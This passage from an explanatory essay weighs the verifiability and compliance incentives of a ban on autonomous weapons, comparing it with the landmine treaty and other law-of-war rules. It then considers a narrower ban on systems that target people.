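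The five left openly because they thought they might need mines against an enemy that had them. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. None of the five had cheated, and better inspections would not have kept them in. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same countries in the same position, and autonomous weapons are probably more useful to them than mines.

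### Would a ban punish those who obey?

Opponents of a ban can argue that if nobody can detect cheating, honest states disarm and dishonest ones gain an advantage. Altmann partly agrees, because he thinks even honest governments would secretly keep weapons if they expected their enemies to do so. He also warns that governments have sometimes used verification as a pretext when they had other reasons to oppose a treaty. Verification matters particularly in the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. Doubts about it were a major issue when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999.

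How much a state would lose by complying with a ban depends on what the ban still allows. If the state can keep drones that follow a marked target, cable-connected drones and automatic missile defences, it keeps most of the improvement in hit rates. A state that broke the ban would have an advantage in attacks where it had no pilot, or no link through which a pilot could mark a target. That advantage could still decide a war between armies of very different sizes.

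The ease of changing software also limits how much a state that obeys the ban would lose if its enemy cheated. If it had the software ready, it could convert its own drones soon after discovering the violation. This makes retaliation a credible threat, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms agreements, since no higher authority can do it. But because conversion is so easy, a ban could collapse within weeks of the first proven violation.

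Defenders of a ban reply that much of the law of war works without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. None of those weapons would win a war, so the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The rules that protect civilians and prisoners are a better comparison. Obeying them can put an army at a disadvantage and armies often break them, but few people would repeal them for that reason. They shape how armies train and give soldiers grounds to refuse an order. A ban on autonomous weapons could do the same and also make the weapons harder to export openly.

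The reply is more convincing for some countries than for others. Austria or Brazil could accept an unverifiable ban at little risk. Estonia, which borders Russia and has a small army, would risk much more.

### A narrower ban

The two-tier approach, which the scholars Schwarz and Dorsey also outline, includes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This ban should be easier to keep than a general one because armies would give up less. They could still let software attack radars, tanks and incoming drones, and a pilot could still mark a soldier as a target.

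The forbidden weapons are also the ones that today's software handles worst. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that drones could distinguish a person from a tank, but that nobody had solved how to tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Stop Killer Robots says that such systems would also carry over biases against some groups, and that developers can reduce these biases but not eliminate them. An army might therefore hesitate to use these weapons near its own troops even without a treaty, but it would be more tempted to use them where it assumes that everyone is an enemy.

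Checking the narrower ban would be only slightly easier. Investigators who recover readable software can see whether it recognises people, but that alone would not prove a violation. Widely used open-source object-recognition programs already recognise people, and a drone may need to do so to avoid them. Investigators would have to show that the software treated a person as a reason to attack.

The narrower ban would also miss some of the worst cases, such as the drone at Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently looking for propane tanks. The ICRC's additional rule would have covered that drone, because it allows only targets that are military by nature. Investigators could also apply that rule more easily to the evidence they found, because a petrol station's propane tank does not belong on a list of purely military targets.
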